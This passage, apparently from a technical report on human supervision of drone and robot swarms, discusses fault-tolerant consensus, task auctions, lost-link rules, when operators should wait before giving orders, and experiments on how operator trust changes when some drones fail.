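In this case one drone did malfunction, but the operator would see a swarm that agreed and seemed to be working normally. After five rounds, the four working drones' values are within 200 metres of one another, at about 7 kilometres. Those values then drift downstream together, and at the end all five drones agree on a search area centred 4 kilometres too far away. The operator could not detect the fault from the final value alone, but could from a graph of each drone's value over time, where four lines would move and one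 would stay flat.

The drones can protect themselves by ignoring extreme values. In one method the survey describes, each drone discards the highest value it hears if that is above its own, and the lowest if that is below its own, then averages the rest with its own value. Drone 1 therefore ignores drone 4's 10 and averages its own value with 4, 6 and 8. In this example, the working drones settle at 6 kilometres. The method guarantees that the working drones will agree on a value within the range of their starting values, here 2 to 8, but not that it will be the exact average of those values, which was 5.

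The guarantee for one faulty drone depends on the network having enough links. For any two groups of drones with no members in common, at least one group must include a drone with three or more neighbours outside its own group. Five drones that can all hear one another meet this condition, because the smaller group has at most two members, which leaves at least three drones outside it. Four drones do not, because if they are split into two pairs, each drone has only two neighbours outside its pair. If one of the five runs out of battery, the guarantee no longer holds, though the method may still work.

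Discarding extreme values can also prevent functioning drones from agreeing. Suppose twenty drones form two groups of ten on either side of a ridge. Each drone receives values from every other drone in its own group but from only one drone in the other. One group starts at 0 and the other at 1. Every drone then discards the only value it receives that differs from its own, and the groups never agree.

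No such filter can detect a drone that starts with a wrong value and then follows the rule. If drone 4 had an old map and started with 10 instead of 5, the average would be 6 rather than 5. The other drones would not notice, because only drone 4 has the data behind its starting value. The survey concludes that a swarm cannot in general compute the exact average when a member may be lying about its own data.

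### Faulty and hostile members

A drone that transmits a wrong value may be broken or controlled by an adversary. *Swarm Oracle* (2025), a study of how robot swarms can reach reliable agreement, argues that neighbouring robots often cannot tell which, because a robot with a dirty sensor and one that deliberately misreports can send the same messages. The study therefore treats both as faults that the swarm must tolerate. It gives each robot a reputation, which a faulty robot can recover if it works properly again. That seems sensible in the valley, where a drone with rain on its lens may be useful again in ten minutes.

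The difference still matters because an adversary can choose the worst moment to act, and several hostile members can work together, in which case ignoring one extreme value in each direction is not enough. Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues (2026) tested this with small ground robots in *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust*. Five normal robots tried to agree on a direction of travel while hostile robots posed as nine additional members. Without protection, all the robots quickly agreed on the direction promoted by the hostile robots and crashed.

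Their solution is for each robot to distrust every link at first. Each robot has a detector that examines physical evidence about a link, such as features of the radio signal, and the detector only has to be right more often than chance. The robot accepts data from a link only when its collected readings give strong enough evidence that the link can be trusted. Kaminsky and colleagues replayed the recordings of 35 trials through this method and an earlier one that trusts links until evidence counts against them. The earlier method let in an average of 70 hostile messages per trial before it had excluded the hostile members, and the robots headed outside the safe range every time. The new method let in no hostile messages, but it needed about 40 readings per link to classify every link correctly. If a swarm had to act in its first few seconds, its robots would therefore have few links from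 which they could accept data.

The experiment used eight slow robots on a floor. The method protects against compromised links, but a drone with a frozen program and a genuine radio might pass the test, so a swarm may need to use this method and also discard extreme values.

There is little evidence about how often hostile members would disrupt other kinds of swarm task. Vojnar, Bierska and Buhnova (2024), in *Scenarios for Trust Management in Swarm Robotics*, collected 31 tasks from 19 papers, including flocking, mapping and spreading information. They looked for ways an untrustworthy member could interfere with each task, but found so little literature that they had to predict many of the weaknesses from the task descriptions. They suggest that a robot should judge its peers before it obeys a command or trusts a report.

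### An auction that leaves the crossing empty

The commander wants someone to watch the crossing at all times, because a driver who goes onto it may die. The order to "keep the crossing under watch" does not specify how important this is compared with the search, so the programmers had to choose a number for this.

Suppose the drones allocate tasks by auction. Each drone subtracts a travel penalty from the new task's score and compares the result with the score of its current task. The drone that would gain the most takes the new task. Watching the crossing scores 5, searching a section of the valley scores 4, and a new sighting scores 8.

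A sighting now appears near the crossing. Travel would take 2 points off its value for drone 5, leaving 6, which is 1 more than drone 5 gets by staying at the crossing. The other drones are further away and would lose 4 points to travel, so the sighting is worth 4 to them, the same as their present search. Drone 5 wins the auction and leaves. The crossing then goes to auction, but after 4 points of travel it is worth only 1 to any other drone, so the others keep searching and no drone watches the crossing.

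No drone malfunctioned, and the auction produced the highest possible total score, raising it from 21 to 22. A better auction algorithm would have produced the same allocation, because the error is in the scores. This is a small example of Verbruggen's objection to playbooks. Whoever chose the values 5 and 8 decided when the swarm would abandon the crossing, perhaps without ever imagining that a bridge might collapse.

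The operator would see a drone speeding toward a promising sighting, which looks like success. The screen might also list the crossing as unassigned, but an operator watching the sighting could easily miss that.

A firm rule would work better than a higher score for the crossing. If the crossing were worth 7 points, the watcher would stay there despite this sighting, which is worth 6 after travel, but it would leave for one directly beside the crossing, which would be worth nearly 8. The rule could require at least one drone to be over the crossing at all times and let a watcher leave only after its replacement arrives. The swarm would then rule out any allocation that broke the rule before it compared scores.

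A firm rule also has unstated exceptions. If the crossing collapses with nobody on it, the commander would want the drone watching it to join the search, but the rule would keep the drone over the wreckage. The operator needs a way to cancel the rule, and the commander has to explain why the watch matters so that the operator knows when to cancel it.

Mistakes in counting evidence can make a bad allocation more likely. Suppose the programmers had scored a sighting at 9 times its probability. If miscounting had raised that probability to 88 per cent, the sighting would score about 8, as in the auction above. At the correct figure of 31 per cent, it would score less than 3, and drone 5 would have stayed at the crossing. One untagged sighting could draw drone 5 away, and an operator who investigated the auction would find nothing wrong with it.

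### An order that reaches three of the five drones

Later in the mission, a rescue helicopter needs to land on the south bank. The operator orders the drones to leave that bank and search the north bank, while drone 5 keeps watching the crossing. Drones 1, 3 and 4 receive the order, but drones 2 and 5 do not because they are behind a ridge.

The three drones that received the new order divide the north bank into four sections, including one for drone 2. Although every drone is following the latest order it received, drone 2 is still on the south bank, where the helicopter is about to land, and a quarter of the north bank has no drone over it.

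Designers should expect that some drones in a swarm may miss an order. Verbruggen cites research that considers it unrealistic, in most situations, to expect reliable communication with every member of a swarm. She also reports that some researchers think it may be hard to abort a mission if a swarm behaves dangerously. A ridge can block an order to abort, just as it can block other orders.

What happens next depends on the lost-link rule, which determines what a drone does when it loses contact. The table shows what would happen in the valley under four possible rules.

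| Lost-link rule | Drone 2, on the south bank | Drone 5, at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the last order | Goes on searching where the helicopter will land | Goes on watching, as the commander wants |
| Hold position | Circles in one place, which the pilot may be able to avoid | Goes on watching, until its battery runs low |
| Return to base | Leaves the south bank, but may cross the helicopter's path | Leaves the crossing unwatched |
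| Move to regain contact | May receive the new order, but may climb into the helicopter's path | May leave the crossing while it looks for a signal |

None of these rules suits both drones. It would be best for drone 5 to continue and drone 2 to go home by a route that avoids likely landing sites. The commander could have asked for this before the flight, because it was foreseeable that a helicopter might come and that someone would still need to watch the crossing. A lost-link rule lets people specify in advance what they want a drone to do when it loses contact, and designers who set one rule for the whole swarm lose some of this opportunity. The problem also arises in war, for example with the Russian V2U, discussed in a later section.

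A lost-link rule also depends on the drone detecting that the link is gone. If the rule requires 60 seconds of silence and the ridge blocks the radio for only 20, drone 2 misses the order and the rule is never triggered. Numbering the orders would solve this. When drone 2 regained contact and reported that it was following order 1, any drone that had order 2 could send it on.

When an obstacle blocks the direct link to a drone, its neighbours can sometimes relay the order. *Agent swarms* (Kinsler, Holman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three drones, in which two cannot reach each other but both can reach the third. However, a faulty relay drone can pass on the wrong order. A drone that receives conflicting versions over two separate routes cannot tell which is right, but with a third route it can follow the majority. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* gives the general requirement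 as 2f + 1 separate routes to withstand f faulty members.

Kinsler and colleagues also show why contact may be hard to recover once a drone has lost it. They model a group that must transmit as little as possible, perhaps to avoid detection. Each drone aims its messages at where it believes the others are, and those beliefs go out of date unless new messages arrive. A badly aimed message does not arrive, so the next one is harder to aim. In the model, the outcome depends on how fast drones can send information relative to how fast it goes out of date. For two drones with equal links and a 5 per cent chance of finding each other by luck, messages are well aimed about 77 per cent of the time if the drones can send information four times as fast as it goes out of date. This falls to 22 per cent if the rates are equal, and to 9 per cent if the drones can send only half as fast.

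Kinsler and colleagues' model leaves out movement and radio details, and a rescue swarm can usually broadcast in all directions, so the valley drones should do better than the model predicts. They also found that a drone can make fewer risky transmissions by no longer sending to members whose replies take too long. But if the valley drones did this, drone 2 would be less likely to hear the next order because it had missed the last one.

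Whether the operator notices the split depends on what the screen shows. If it shows only that the order was sent, the operator may tell the pilot that the south bank is clear. If it shows acknowledgements, the operator can see that only three of the five drones have responded and can delay the landing. The software could also hold every drone until all five have acknowledged the order. That would keep the swarm together, but one drone behind a ridge would keep all the others on the south bank. For this order, it is safer to let the three leave at once and warn the pilot about the other two. Waiting would have been safer if the order had been for all five to change altitude together to avoid a collision. An order can also reach every drone at the wrong moment, and experimenters have measured when an operator does better to wait.

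## Experiments on when to leave a swarm alone

A swarm can do better when its operator leaves it alone for a while after a command. Its members need time to adjust to one another, and a new command that arrives too early can delay this or split the group. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues call this effect neglect benevolence in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012). By contrast, people who supervise several independent robots usually assume that a robot does worse the longer they ignore it.

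### How a second order can break up a swarm

When the operator in that study broadcast a heading, each simulated ground robot misjudged it by a random angle. Every two seconds, each robot then replaced its heading with the average of its own and those of its neighbours within 4 metres. If every robot can sense every other, they settle on a common heading after one round, but a spread-out group needs more rounds.

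Suppose three such robots stand in a row, 2.2 metres apart, and move at the study's speed of half a metre per second. The operator orders them north. The middle robot heads north, but one outer robot heads 40 degrees too far west and the other 40 degrees too far east. Each outer robot can sense only the middle one, so its error halves every two seconds, to 20, 10, 5 and then 2.5 degrees. The outer robots end up about 3.5 metres from the middle one, and all three travel north together.

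Now suppose the operator repeats the order after four seconds and the outer robots misjudge it by 40 degrees again. Four seconds later they are 4.2 metres from the middle robot. They can no longer sense it, so they never correct their remaining error of 20 degrees, and the group breaks into three.

*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) formally defines neglect benevolence, and Sycara (2016) presents the definition in a lecture, *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*. The definition uses the rules by which the swarm moves, a measure of performance, one operator input and a set of goal states. A state of the swarm is neglect benevolent if applying the input in that state leads to worse performance than applying it later. The system exhibits neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state.

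Under this definition, an early order can do harm even if the swarm stays together. For example, a ring of drones might be starting to shrink from a radius of 100 metres to 20, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each second, when the operator decides on a radius of 50 metres instead. If the operator sends the new order at once, the drones slow down as they approach 50 and take 38 seconds to come within a metre of it. If the operator waits nine seconds, the ring shrinks much faster under the old order and reaches 51 metres, and the new order only has to keep it there. If the operator waits 15 seconds, the ring shrinks too far and takes 40 seconds in all.

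Nagavalli and colleagues proved that the effect exists for a class of linear systems, which Sycara describes as all stable systems with fixed linear rules. The ring is a simple member of this class. In one of Sycara's examples, robots changing formation did best when the input came at 20.6 seconds; 10.0 seconds was too early. In another, an immediate order split the swarm, and only four robots reached the new goal. All of them reached it when the order was delayed. A student poster by Thome (2014) describes a demonstration with real TurtleBots, which are small wheeled robots.

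### Operators with a 20-second delay

Walker and colleagues asked 21 people to guide 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre area and find 40 coloured targets. A target counted only if six or more robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm could find little. Participants could stop the robots, give them a heading, or switch on spacing constraints, which pushed apart robots closer than 1.5 metres and pulled together those more than 3 metres apart.

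Every participant did the task under three conditions, in random order. One had no delay. In another, commands took 10 seconds to reach the robots and the picture took 10 seconds to come back, so operators waited 20 seconds to see any effect. The third had the same delay, but the screen also showed where each robot would be up to 20 seconds after the displayed picture.

| Average per participant | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
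|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Commands given | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Connectivity here is zero when the swarm has split and rises as the links between robots become denser. With a delay, people gave fewer commands and their swarms held together better. Walker and colleagues take this as evidence for neglect benevolence, because the delay made operators wait, which gave the swarm time to settle.

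The evidence is indirect, however. With the delay and no prediction, the swarms were better connected than with no delay, but people found fewer targets, so holding the swarm together was only part of the task. The delay also meant that people saw out-of-date information, and the study cannot separate the harm from that and the benefit of waiting. A more direct test would give all participants up-to-date information and make some of them pause between commands.

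The operators also differed in how often they switched on the spacing constraints. Those who seldom did so gave the robots time to agree on a direction, which the robots did after 74 per cent of heading commands, but these swarms covered less ground. Operators who used the constraints more often had swarms that were better connected but strayed further from the ordered heading. Both groups found about the same number of targets. A swarm can therefore settle in direction before it settles in spacing, and how long an operator should wait depends on whether the task needs settled direction or settled spacing.

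### Learning the best moment

*Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) tested how well operators could choose when to give a swarm an input. The swarm was moving towards one formation when the operator needed it to form another, and the researchers compared the moment the operator chose with the calculated best one. They found that people could learn to approximate the best timing, and that displays could help by showing the quantities the robots were bringing into agreement.

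This kind of help matters because a change of formation is hard to recognise. According to Sycara, people identify a group partly by its members' shared speed and direction, and robots moving from a circle to an S-shape offer few such cues. Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) report in *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* that operators approached the best performance faster when a display used these principles of perception than when it showed only the robots' positions.

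Seeing more of the swarm may not be enough to teach operators to wait. *Human-Swarm Interaction* (Kolling, 2017) summarises a 2016 experiment in which operators had to work without an overall view. Trained and expert operators showed signs of learning to wait, but participants who saw the whole swarm in their first trial learned no faster than those who never saw it.

The 2015 result comes from a task for which researchers could calculate the right answer. On a real search, nobody can tell the operator afterwards that 20 seconds would have been better than 10, so operators may learn timing much more slowly in the field than in a simulator.

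### Selecting robots or placing beacons

How an operator controls a swarm also affects how much of it a mistimed order disturbs. In a paper also called *Human-Swarm Interaction*, Kolling, Sycara and colleagues (2013) compared two methods with 32 people, mostly students. Some participants drew a rectangle around a group of robots and chose a behaviour for them. Others placed virtual beacons on the map, and any robot that came within range of a beacon adopted its behaviour until the operator removed the beacon. The robots had to find objects that appeared at random, collect information from them and relay it to a base. After 25 minutes of training, each person completed seven five-minute missions with 50 to 200 simulated robots.

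With 100 robots, people who selected robots averaged a score of 779, and people who placed beacons averaged 627. Each selection instruction affected about 10 robots, and each beacon instruction about 30. Beacon users gave fewer instructions, 39 per mission compared with 56, but changed robots' behaviour more than twice as often. Those whose beacons affected more robots tended to score lower. Kolling and colleagues suggest that beacons need more training, partly because mistakes persist, as a badly placed beacon keeps redirecting robots that arrive after the operator has looked away.

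Among people who selected robots, those who gave more instructions scored no lower and, if anything, higher, especially with the largest swarms, though better operators may have been more active. The extra instructions probably did no harm because each one reached a small group and left the rest working, whereas a heading command in the 2012 study reset every robot. The advice to wait may therefore apply mainly to orders sent to the whole swarm.

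Kolling and colleagues also measured how the robots performed when they moved at random and nobody intervened. On an open map, these robots collected 64 per cent of the available information, compared with 49 per cent for people who selected robots and 38 per cent for people who placed beacons. On the three most complicated maps, the people and the unattended robots did about equally well. The task suited random movement, and a real mission would include surprises that only a person might understand. Still, tests of swarm control methods should include this comparison, because operators may feel useful while making the result worse.

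### Steering through a helper robot

Some groups, such as birds near an airfield, cannot take orders. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (Yadav, Jörg and Jain, 2026) studied how a person might steer such a group through a robot that acts like a sheepdog. In virtual reality, 24 people had 90 seconds to drive 25 simulated animals into a pen. They either piloted the robot with a joystick or pressed buttons for "flank left", "flank right", "drive" and "stop". After a button press, the robot kept adjusting its path around the edge of the flock until the person chose another command. Each participant tried both methods with a tight flock and a looser one.

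People penned 20 animals on average with the buttons and 10 with the joystick. They also rated the work as less demanding with the buttons (9.66 against 11.87 on a 21-point scale). The advantage of the buttons was no greater with the loose flock, although that flock was harder to herd and sometimes split. Even one straggler could shift the calculated centre of the flock, so the researchers made the software ignore groups of fewer than three. This kept the helper behind the main flock, but it would be a poor choice if the operator intended to bring in every animal.

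The study suggests that software can make the frequent small corrections while the person gives only occasional orders, although it did not vary how long people waited or measure trust. But ten of the 24 participants preferred the joystick, including one who wanted control over the helper "at all times". The averages do not show whether those ten herded worse with the joystick, but a wish for control may lead some operators to intervene when waiting would work better.

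### When a settling swarm looks disobedient

The experiments on timing did not measure trust either, but they suggest how a lack of it could make a swarm perform badly. Just after an order, a swarm that is still settling can look as if it is disobeying. In the example of the three robots, two are heading the wrong way when the operator first looks. An operator who already doubts the swarm may repeat the order and so cause the disorder they feared. If a bad result lowers trust more than a good one restores it, as in the model by Williams and colleagues, this operator will intervene even sooner next time.

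A calmer operator with the same robots would see them settle and have good reason to rely on them. How trustworthy a swarm is therefore depends partly on who operates it, and a test with patient experts may overstate how well the swarm will work for a nervous beginner. This account goes beyond the evidence. In the 2012 study, people gave the most commands when there was no delay. Their swarms were least connected in that condition, but they also found the most targets. An experiment could test the idea by asking operators, before each command, how much they trust the swarm.

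Repeating an order is sometimes right, for example when a ridge has blocked the signal. To judge this, the operator needs to see which drones have acknowledged the order and whether their headings are converging. Numbering the orders helps a drone catch up on one it missed. It also makes repetition harmless, because a drone that already has order 2 can ignore a second copy and continue settling.

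A display of the swarm's next state would help more directly, because it could show an anxious operator what will happen if they do nothing. The 2012 display only extended each robot's path in a straight line at constant speed, without predicting how the averaging would turn the robots. A better version would simulate the swarm's own rules. But if one drone's program has frozen, the simulation may predict an agreement that never happens, and the operator will wait too long. Showing the swarm's actual progress beside the prediction would reveal the problem, because the two would increasingly differ.

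Software could also choose when to intervene. Nagavalli and colleagues proposed such aids in 2014 because people have limited ability to judge the timing. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, suggests estimating how much a swarm still needs to be left alone from the time since the last intervention, how accurately the swarm is following its heading and how well it holds together. An aid that delays an order until the swarm is ready would need to notify the operator of the delay, or the swarm would seem to ignore the order.

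### Missions that leave no time to wait

Even on an urgent mission, an early order may not produce an early result. The operator of the shrinking ring waited nine seconds and finished 29 seconds sooner. Sycara reports that a swarm can meet some deadlines only if the operator delays the input. *Controlling the Swarm* (2026) offers some support from simulations without human operators. A controller that steered selected leaders 71 per cent of the time met its requirements in 57 of 60 runs, compared with 55 for one that steered them constantly. The difference is too small to show that pausing is better, but pausing did no visible harm. With deadlines shorter than about seven seconds, the swarm did not have time to settle.

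The objection is stronger when a partial response now is worth more than a complete one later. If someone is drowning, four drones that arrive at once may be more useful than forty that arrive together a minute later. The same is true of the order to clear the helicopter's landing site. The formal definition allows for this because the best moment depends on the measure of performance. Waiting may make the last drone arrive sooner but the first one arrive later. An aid that uses the wrong measure could delay an urgent order and cause a loss of intent even though it calculated correctly.

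Designers can also shorten the settling time. In a comparison that Sycara presents, robots that recognised a leader and passed on its instruction responded in 20 rounds, while robots that only averaged with their neighbours, without recognising the leader, needed 4,000. The faster method followed the operator's intent more accurately, but the swarm spread out more when robots made errors. Sycara also warns that the swarm may lose some of the resilience of distributed coordination. Designers could reserve the faster method for urgent orders, but a mistaken order would spread just as quickly.

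## Experiments on trust when some drones fail

A large swarm can lose some of its drones and still finish its task, so an operator who sees a few fail has to judge whether to keep relying on the rest. Researchers have studied this judgement by showing people simulated swarms, disabling some of the robots, and asking how willing they would be to rely on the swarm again. Much of this work comes from the United States Air Force Research Laboratory and two universities in Pittsburgh.

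### Whether distrust spreads from one drone to the others

Psychologists have two theories about how a person's trust changes when one part of a system fails. According to component-specific trust theory, people judge each part on its own record. According to system-wide trust theory, they lose some trust in every part, including those that work perfectly. In *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, Mator and Piper trace the evidence for system-wide trust to a 2009 experiment by Keller and Rice, in which errors by unreliable automated aids lowered people's trust in reliable ones.

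Mator and Piper call component-specific trust the ideal, because unrelated errors would not bias the operator. That makes sense for a fuel gauge and a radar, but the drones in a swarm are often identical, so one drone's failure can be evidence about the others. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a batch of drones has bad batteries. On each flight, one drone in five fails if the batteries are bad, and one in a hundred fails if they are good. Before the flight, any given drone has about a 3 per cent chance of failing. If the first drone fails for no visible reason, the chance of a bad batch rises to 69 per cent and the next drone's chance of failing rises to 14 per cent, so the operator is right to trust the whole swarm less. If the first drone hit a bird, the operator has learned nothing about the batteries and should trust the others as before.

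A fall in trust across the whole swarm is therefore not always a mistake. To show that it is, an experimenter would have to control what participants believe caused the failures.

### Swarms that lost up to half their robots

In an early experiment led by Capiola in 2020, participants watched six recordings of a simulated swarm searching for targets. The swarm lost the use of a different share of its robots in each recording. Participants were more willing to rely on the swarm in a future search when it had lost 5 or 15 per cent of its robots than when it had lost 20 or 50 per cent. But they could not intervene, and they had nothing to gain or lose from the swarm's performance.

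*Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions, Reliance Intentions*, by Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues, reported an experiment with 23 participants in 2021. Each participant supervised 256 simulated robots through six three-minute searches and earned ten cents for every target the swarm found. One minute into each search, between 5 and 50 per cent of the robots degraded. After that, the participant could change the swarm's heading once.

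After each search, participants rated the swarm's trustworthiness and their willingness to rely on it, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers also timed how long each person waited before changing the heading. They treated a long wait as a sign of trust and a quick change as a sign of lost trust.

| Robots degraded | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness (average rating) | 3.67 | 3.36 | 3.27 | 3.41 | 3.12 | 3.09 |
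| Willingness to rely (average rating) | 3.60 | 3.39 | 3.13 | 3.37 | 3.05 | 3.22 |
| Seconds before changing the heading | 33.3 | 19.1 | 25.0 | 26.0 | 28.5 | 14.2 |

Ratings tended to fall as more robots failed, but none of the differences was statistically significant. This null result is weak evidence against the 2020 finding, because the pandemic cut the experiment short. Hamdan and colleagues calculated that 23 people were enough to detect an effect that explained 5 per cent of the variation in scores, but the effects they observed explained 3 or 4 per cent. The swarms also varied more than in the 2020 recordings, because each participant steered differently.

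People's ratings had almost no correlation with how long they waited (−0.01 and −0.10, on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The two ratings were moderately correlated with each other, at 0.35. People may not act on the trust they report, but waiting time may also be a poor measure of trust. An operator who has learned that early orders can break up a swarm might wait without trusting it at all. Another might trust the swarm completely and still turn it at once because there are more targets to the east.

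*Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, a study of 32 people supervising simulated drones, notes that some earlier experiments support the idea that people rely more on reliable machines because they trust them more, while others contradict it. If a military service surveys its operators' trust in a swarm, their answers may therefore not predict when they will override it.

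People may also misjudge how many robots have failed. In *Is something amiss?*, Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2021) showed online participants 21 30-second clips of robots flocking while different shares of them degraded. The share of degraded robots affected whether people noticed a problem, how accurately they estimated its size and how confident they were. The researchers had expected these measures to change steadily as more robots failed, but they did not. The researchers also mention that, apparently in the 2020 experiment, people were least willing to trust the swarms with the most degraded robots, even though those swarms collected the most targets.

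Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, returned to the question with an online study designed to avoid the earlier problems. This time they adjusted statistically for the number of targets each swarm found, and participants were still less willing to rely on a swarm when more of its robots were degraded. Participants also thought that such a swarm held together and avoided obstacles less well, found fewer targets and explored less efficiently.

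Capiola and colleagues see this as support for system-wide trust theory. It suggests that visible failures reduce trust in a swarm to some extent, beyond any effect on its results. But people rated the swarm as a whole, so the ratings do not show whether they had lost trust in the robots that still worked. They may have reasoned that a swarm with half its robots missing has less spare capacity for the next search. A sharper test would be to replace the failed robots with new ones and then ask people how much they trust the robots that kept working.

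### Judging a swarm by its appearance

An operator watching a search can see the robots but not the targets they have missed. In *Predicting Trust in Human Control of Swarms via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Nam, Walker and colleagues (2017) found that people based their decisions more on the swarm's physical characteristics than on its performance. Trust was most closely associated with how well the robots' headings lined up and how thinly the robots were spread.

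Nam, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots*, then varied who steered the swarm. Twenty people supervised 32 simulated robots searching for 100 hidden targets. In some five-minute searches the person chose the swarm's heading, and in others a search algorithm did. In a third arrangement, control could switch between the two, and the software recommended switching when the swarm was finding few targets. Participants rated their trust at least every 30 seconds on a slider from −10 (strong distrust) to +10 (strong trust).

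| | Person steers | Shared control | Software steers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust | 5.09 | 4.01 | 2.57 |
| Targets found | 74.3 | 66.4 | 55.6 |
| Correlation between trust and current performance | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0.14 |

Nam and colleagues suggest that people trusted the automatic search least because it excluded them from decisions. But the automatic search also found about 19 fewer targets than people did, so even someone who knew exactly how well it performed would have trusted it less. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations, but one using an algorithm that searched exactly as well as the participants could.

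Within a single search, trust hardly followed performance, even though the screen displayed the number of targets found. The correlation was slightly stronger when the software steered, perhaps because people then had more attention free to watch. Earlier research on automation mostly found the opposite, that people lose track of events when a machine takes over. A correlation of 0.14 is too weak to overturn that finding, but it suggests that constant steering can distract an operator from the results.

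The visual cues that prompted people to intervene also depended on how control was divided, so people were not applying one fixed idea of what a healthy swarm looks like. When they did all the steering, they tended to correct the swarm when its headings were scattered and the group was compact. Under shared control, they tended to correct it when its headings were better aligned and the group was spread out.

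These differences were often small. In the manual searches, the swarm covered an average of 2,160 square metres when people made corrections and 2,229 at other times. Nam and colleagues treated each sixtieth of a second as a separate observation, which gave them more than a million observations from 20 people. With that many, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Their method of identifying corrections is still useful. Participants steered by drawing a line on the screen, and earlier data had linked short lines to dissatisfaction with the swarm and long ones to dissatisfaction with the area it was searching. Hamdan and colleagues' waiting time does not distinguish between these two kinds of dissatisfaction.

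In *Towards understanding the impact of swarm motion on human trust* (2025), Abu-Aisheh, Suneesh and colleagues found that appearance mattered less. In 20 trials, novices used a cloakroom run by a swarm that moved either in a grid or more organically, with performance kept the same for both. Performance and reliability were the main influences on trust, while the kind of motion affected only how predictable the swarm seemed. The two sets of results may be compatible. A cloakroom user can easily tell whether the right coat has arrived, but someone searching for targets in an unknown area has no such check and may judge by the swarm's appearance instead.

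### Warmth and competence

Miyauchi, Groß and Chen (2026), in *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, studied people's social impressions of robot swarms. Psychologists have found that people judge one another largely on warmth, which concerns intentions, and competence, which concerns ability. Miyauchi and colleagues asked 90 online participants to watch groups of ten simulated robots look for a hidden zone and gather in it as quickly as possible. The researchers varied the robots' speed, the distance they kept from one another, and how long each robot broadcast the zone's location before going there. This produced 125 different swarms, and each participant rated 15 of them on scales from 1 to 7.

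People rated swarms that broadcast for longer as warmer, apparently because the robots seemed to be helping each other. They rated swarms that kept further apart as more competent. Speed had no detectable effect on either rating, although it affected how soon the robots finished the task, which people had been told to care about.

Miyauchi and colleagues then examined which swarms people would choose as teammates. On a common scale, the weights for predicting this choice were 0.92 for perceived competence, 0.74 for perceived warmth and 0.12 for the actual time taken. Part of that gap may come from the method. Each person rated a swarm's competence, its warmth and their preference for it as a teammate right after watching it, so a general liking for the swarm could have raised all three ratings. Choosing a swarm as a teammate is also not quite the same as trusting it.

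In a second experiment, 16 people each steered one robot while the other nine ran automatically. These operators broadly agreed with the observers about which swarms were warm and competent. But they gave lower scores than the observers had to the swarms that had seemed both warm and competent, and higher scores to those that had seemed neither. The researchers attribute the difference to steering a robot rather than watching. Some of the difference would probably have appeared anyway, because the researchers had chosen the swarms by their first ratings, and extreme scores tend to move towards the average on a second measurement.

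For a drone swarm, the danger is that designers could adjust these features to win operators' trust. Wider spacing might make a search swarm look more capable even over thick forest, where it could leave gaps between the drones' camera views. Operators would then trust the swarm more even though it searched less reliably.

### Models of how trust changes

If software could estimate an operator's trust during a mission, it could warn when that trust was too high or too low without repeatedly asking the operator to rate it. In *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms*, Nam, Walker and colleagues (2020) represent trust as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and rewards for states or actions. The states in their model include the factors that affect trust.

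The researchers cannot observe what an operator finds rewarding, so they use inverse reinforcement learning to infer rewards that would explain the operator's recorded behaviour. They then use the learned behaviour to predict trust. Compared with an existing model, their versions reduced the prediction error by up to 39.6 per cent when the person steered, 36.5 per cent under shared control and 28.8 per cent when the software steered.

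*A Kalman estimation model of human trust in supervisory control* reports better predictions than inverse reinforcement learning on the 2018 data. A Kalman filter first predicts a value and then corrects it with new evidence:

new estimate = prediction + K × (evidence − prediction)

The gain K determines how much the evidence changes the estimate. If K is 0.2, a prediction of 60 and evidence pointing to 40 give a new estimate of 56. When this is applied to trust, a person has an expectation of the swarm and adjusts it after seeing what the swarm does. With a fixed K, good and bad surprises of the same size change trust by the same amount.

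The model by Williams and colleagues does not have this symmetry. For most of the trust scale, its equation is

T[k+1] = A·T[k] + B·P[k] + G·w

where T is trust from 0 to 100 per cent, P is performance, w represents environmental conditions and k counts the steps, which are seconds. The weights A, B and G change when performance crosses a threshold. A value of A closer to 1 means that trust changes more slowly.

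For the group that Williams and colleagues call pessimistic, A was 0.988 after poor performance and 0.997 after good performance. Trust therefore closes 1.2 per cent of the gap to its new level each second when the swarm does badly, but only 0.3 per cent when it does well. As an invented example, suppose poor performance moves trust towards 20 per cent and good performance moves it towards 80. If an operator's trust starts at 80 per cent, one minute of poor performance lowers it to 49. A minute of good performance then raises it only to 54, and it needs about ten minutes of good performance to get back to 75.

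The group's fitted values for G imply gentler swings than this. The fitted values of B are negative, so above the threshold, better performance would slightly lower trust. That is hard to believe, and the model may describe how quickly these people's trust changed better than it explains why.

The pessimistic group, whose trust recovered more slowly than it fell, made up about a third of the people in the study. In the largest group (59 per cent), trust rose and fell at similar speeds by this measure, and in 8 per cent of people it rose faster than it fell. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* that people who had watched a single robot fail regained confidence after seeing it succeed, without any apology or explanation from the robot.

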